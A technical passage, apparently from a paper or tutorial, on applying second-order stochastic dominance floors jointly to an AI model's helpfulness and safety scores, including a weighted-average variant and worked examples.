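A joint second-order floor would compare the expected value of every nondecreasing concave function of both scores. It would still allow the model to answer carefully every time, because the careful answer scores 2 on both measures, the reference averages 1.4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and a concave function's expected value is never higher than its value at the average scores. Checking every such function is difficult. Haskell and Jain point out that no simple family, such as the shortfalls below each threshold, generates all the concave functions of several variables. They therefore suggest testing a smaller family, which keeps the problem linear.

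In practice, a developer can put second-order floors on a few weighted averages of the two scores, such as ½ · safety + ½ · helpfulness. If each score is either 0 or 1, every reference answer in the example with separate floors has a weighted average of ½, while half of the new model's answers average 1 and half average 0, so the new model fails at a threshold of ½. In the three-response example, always answering carefully passes for every choice of weights. The developer has to put safety and helpfulness on comparable scales, and each extra set of weights adds thresholds to check.
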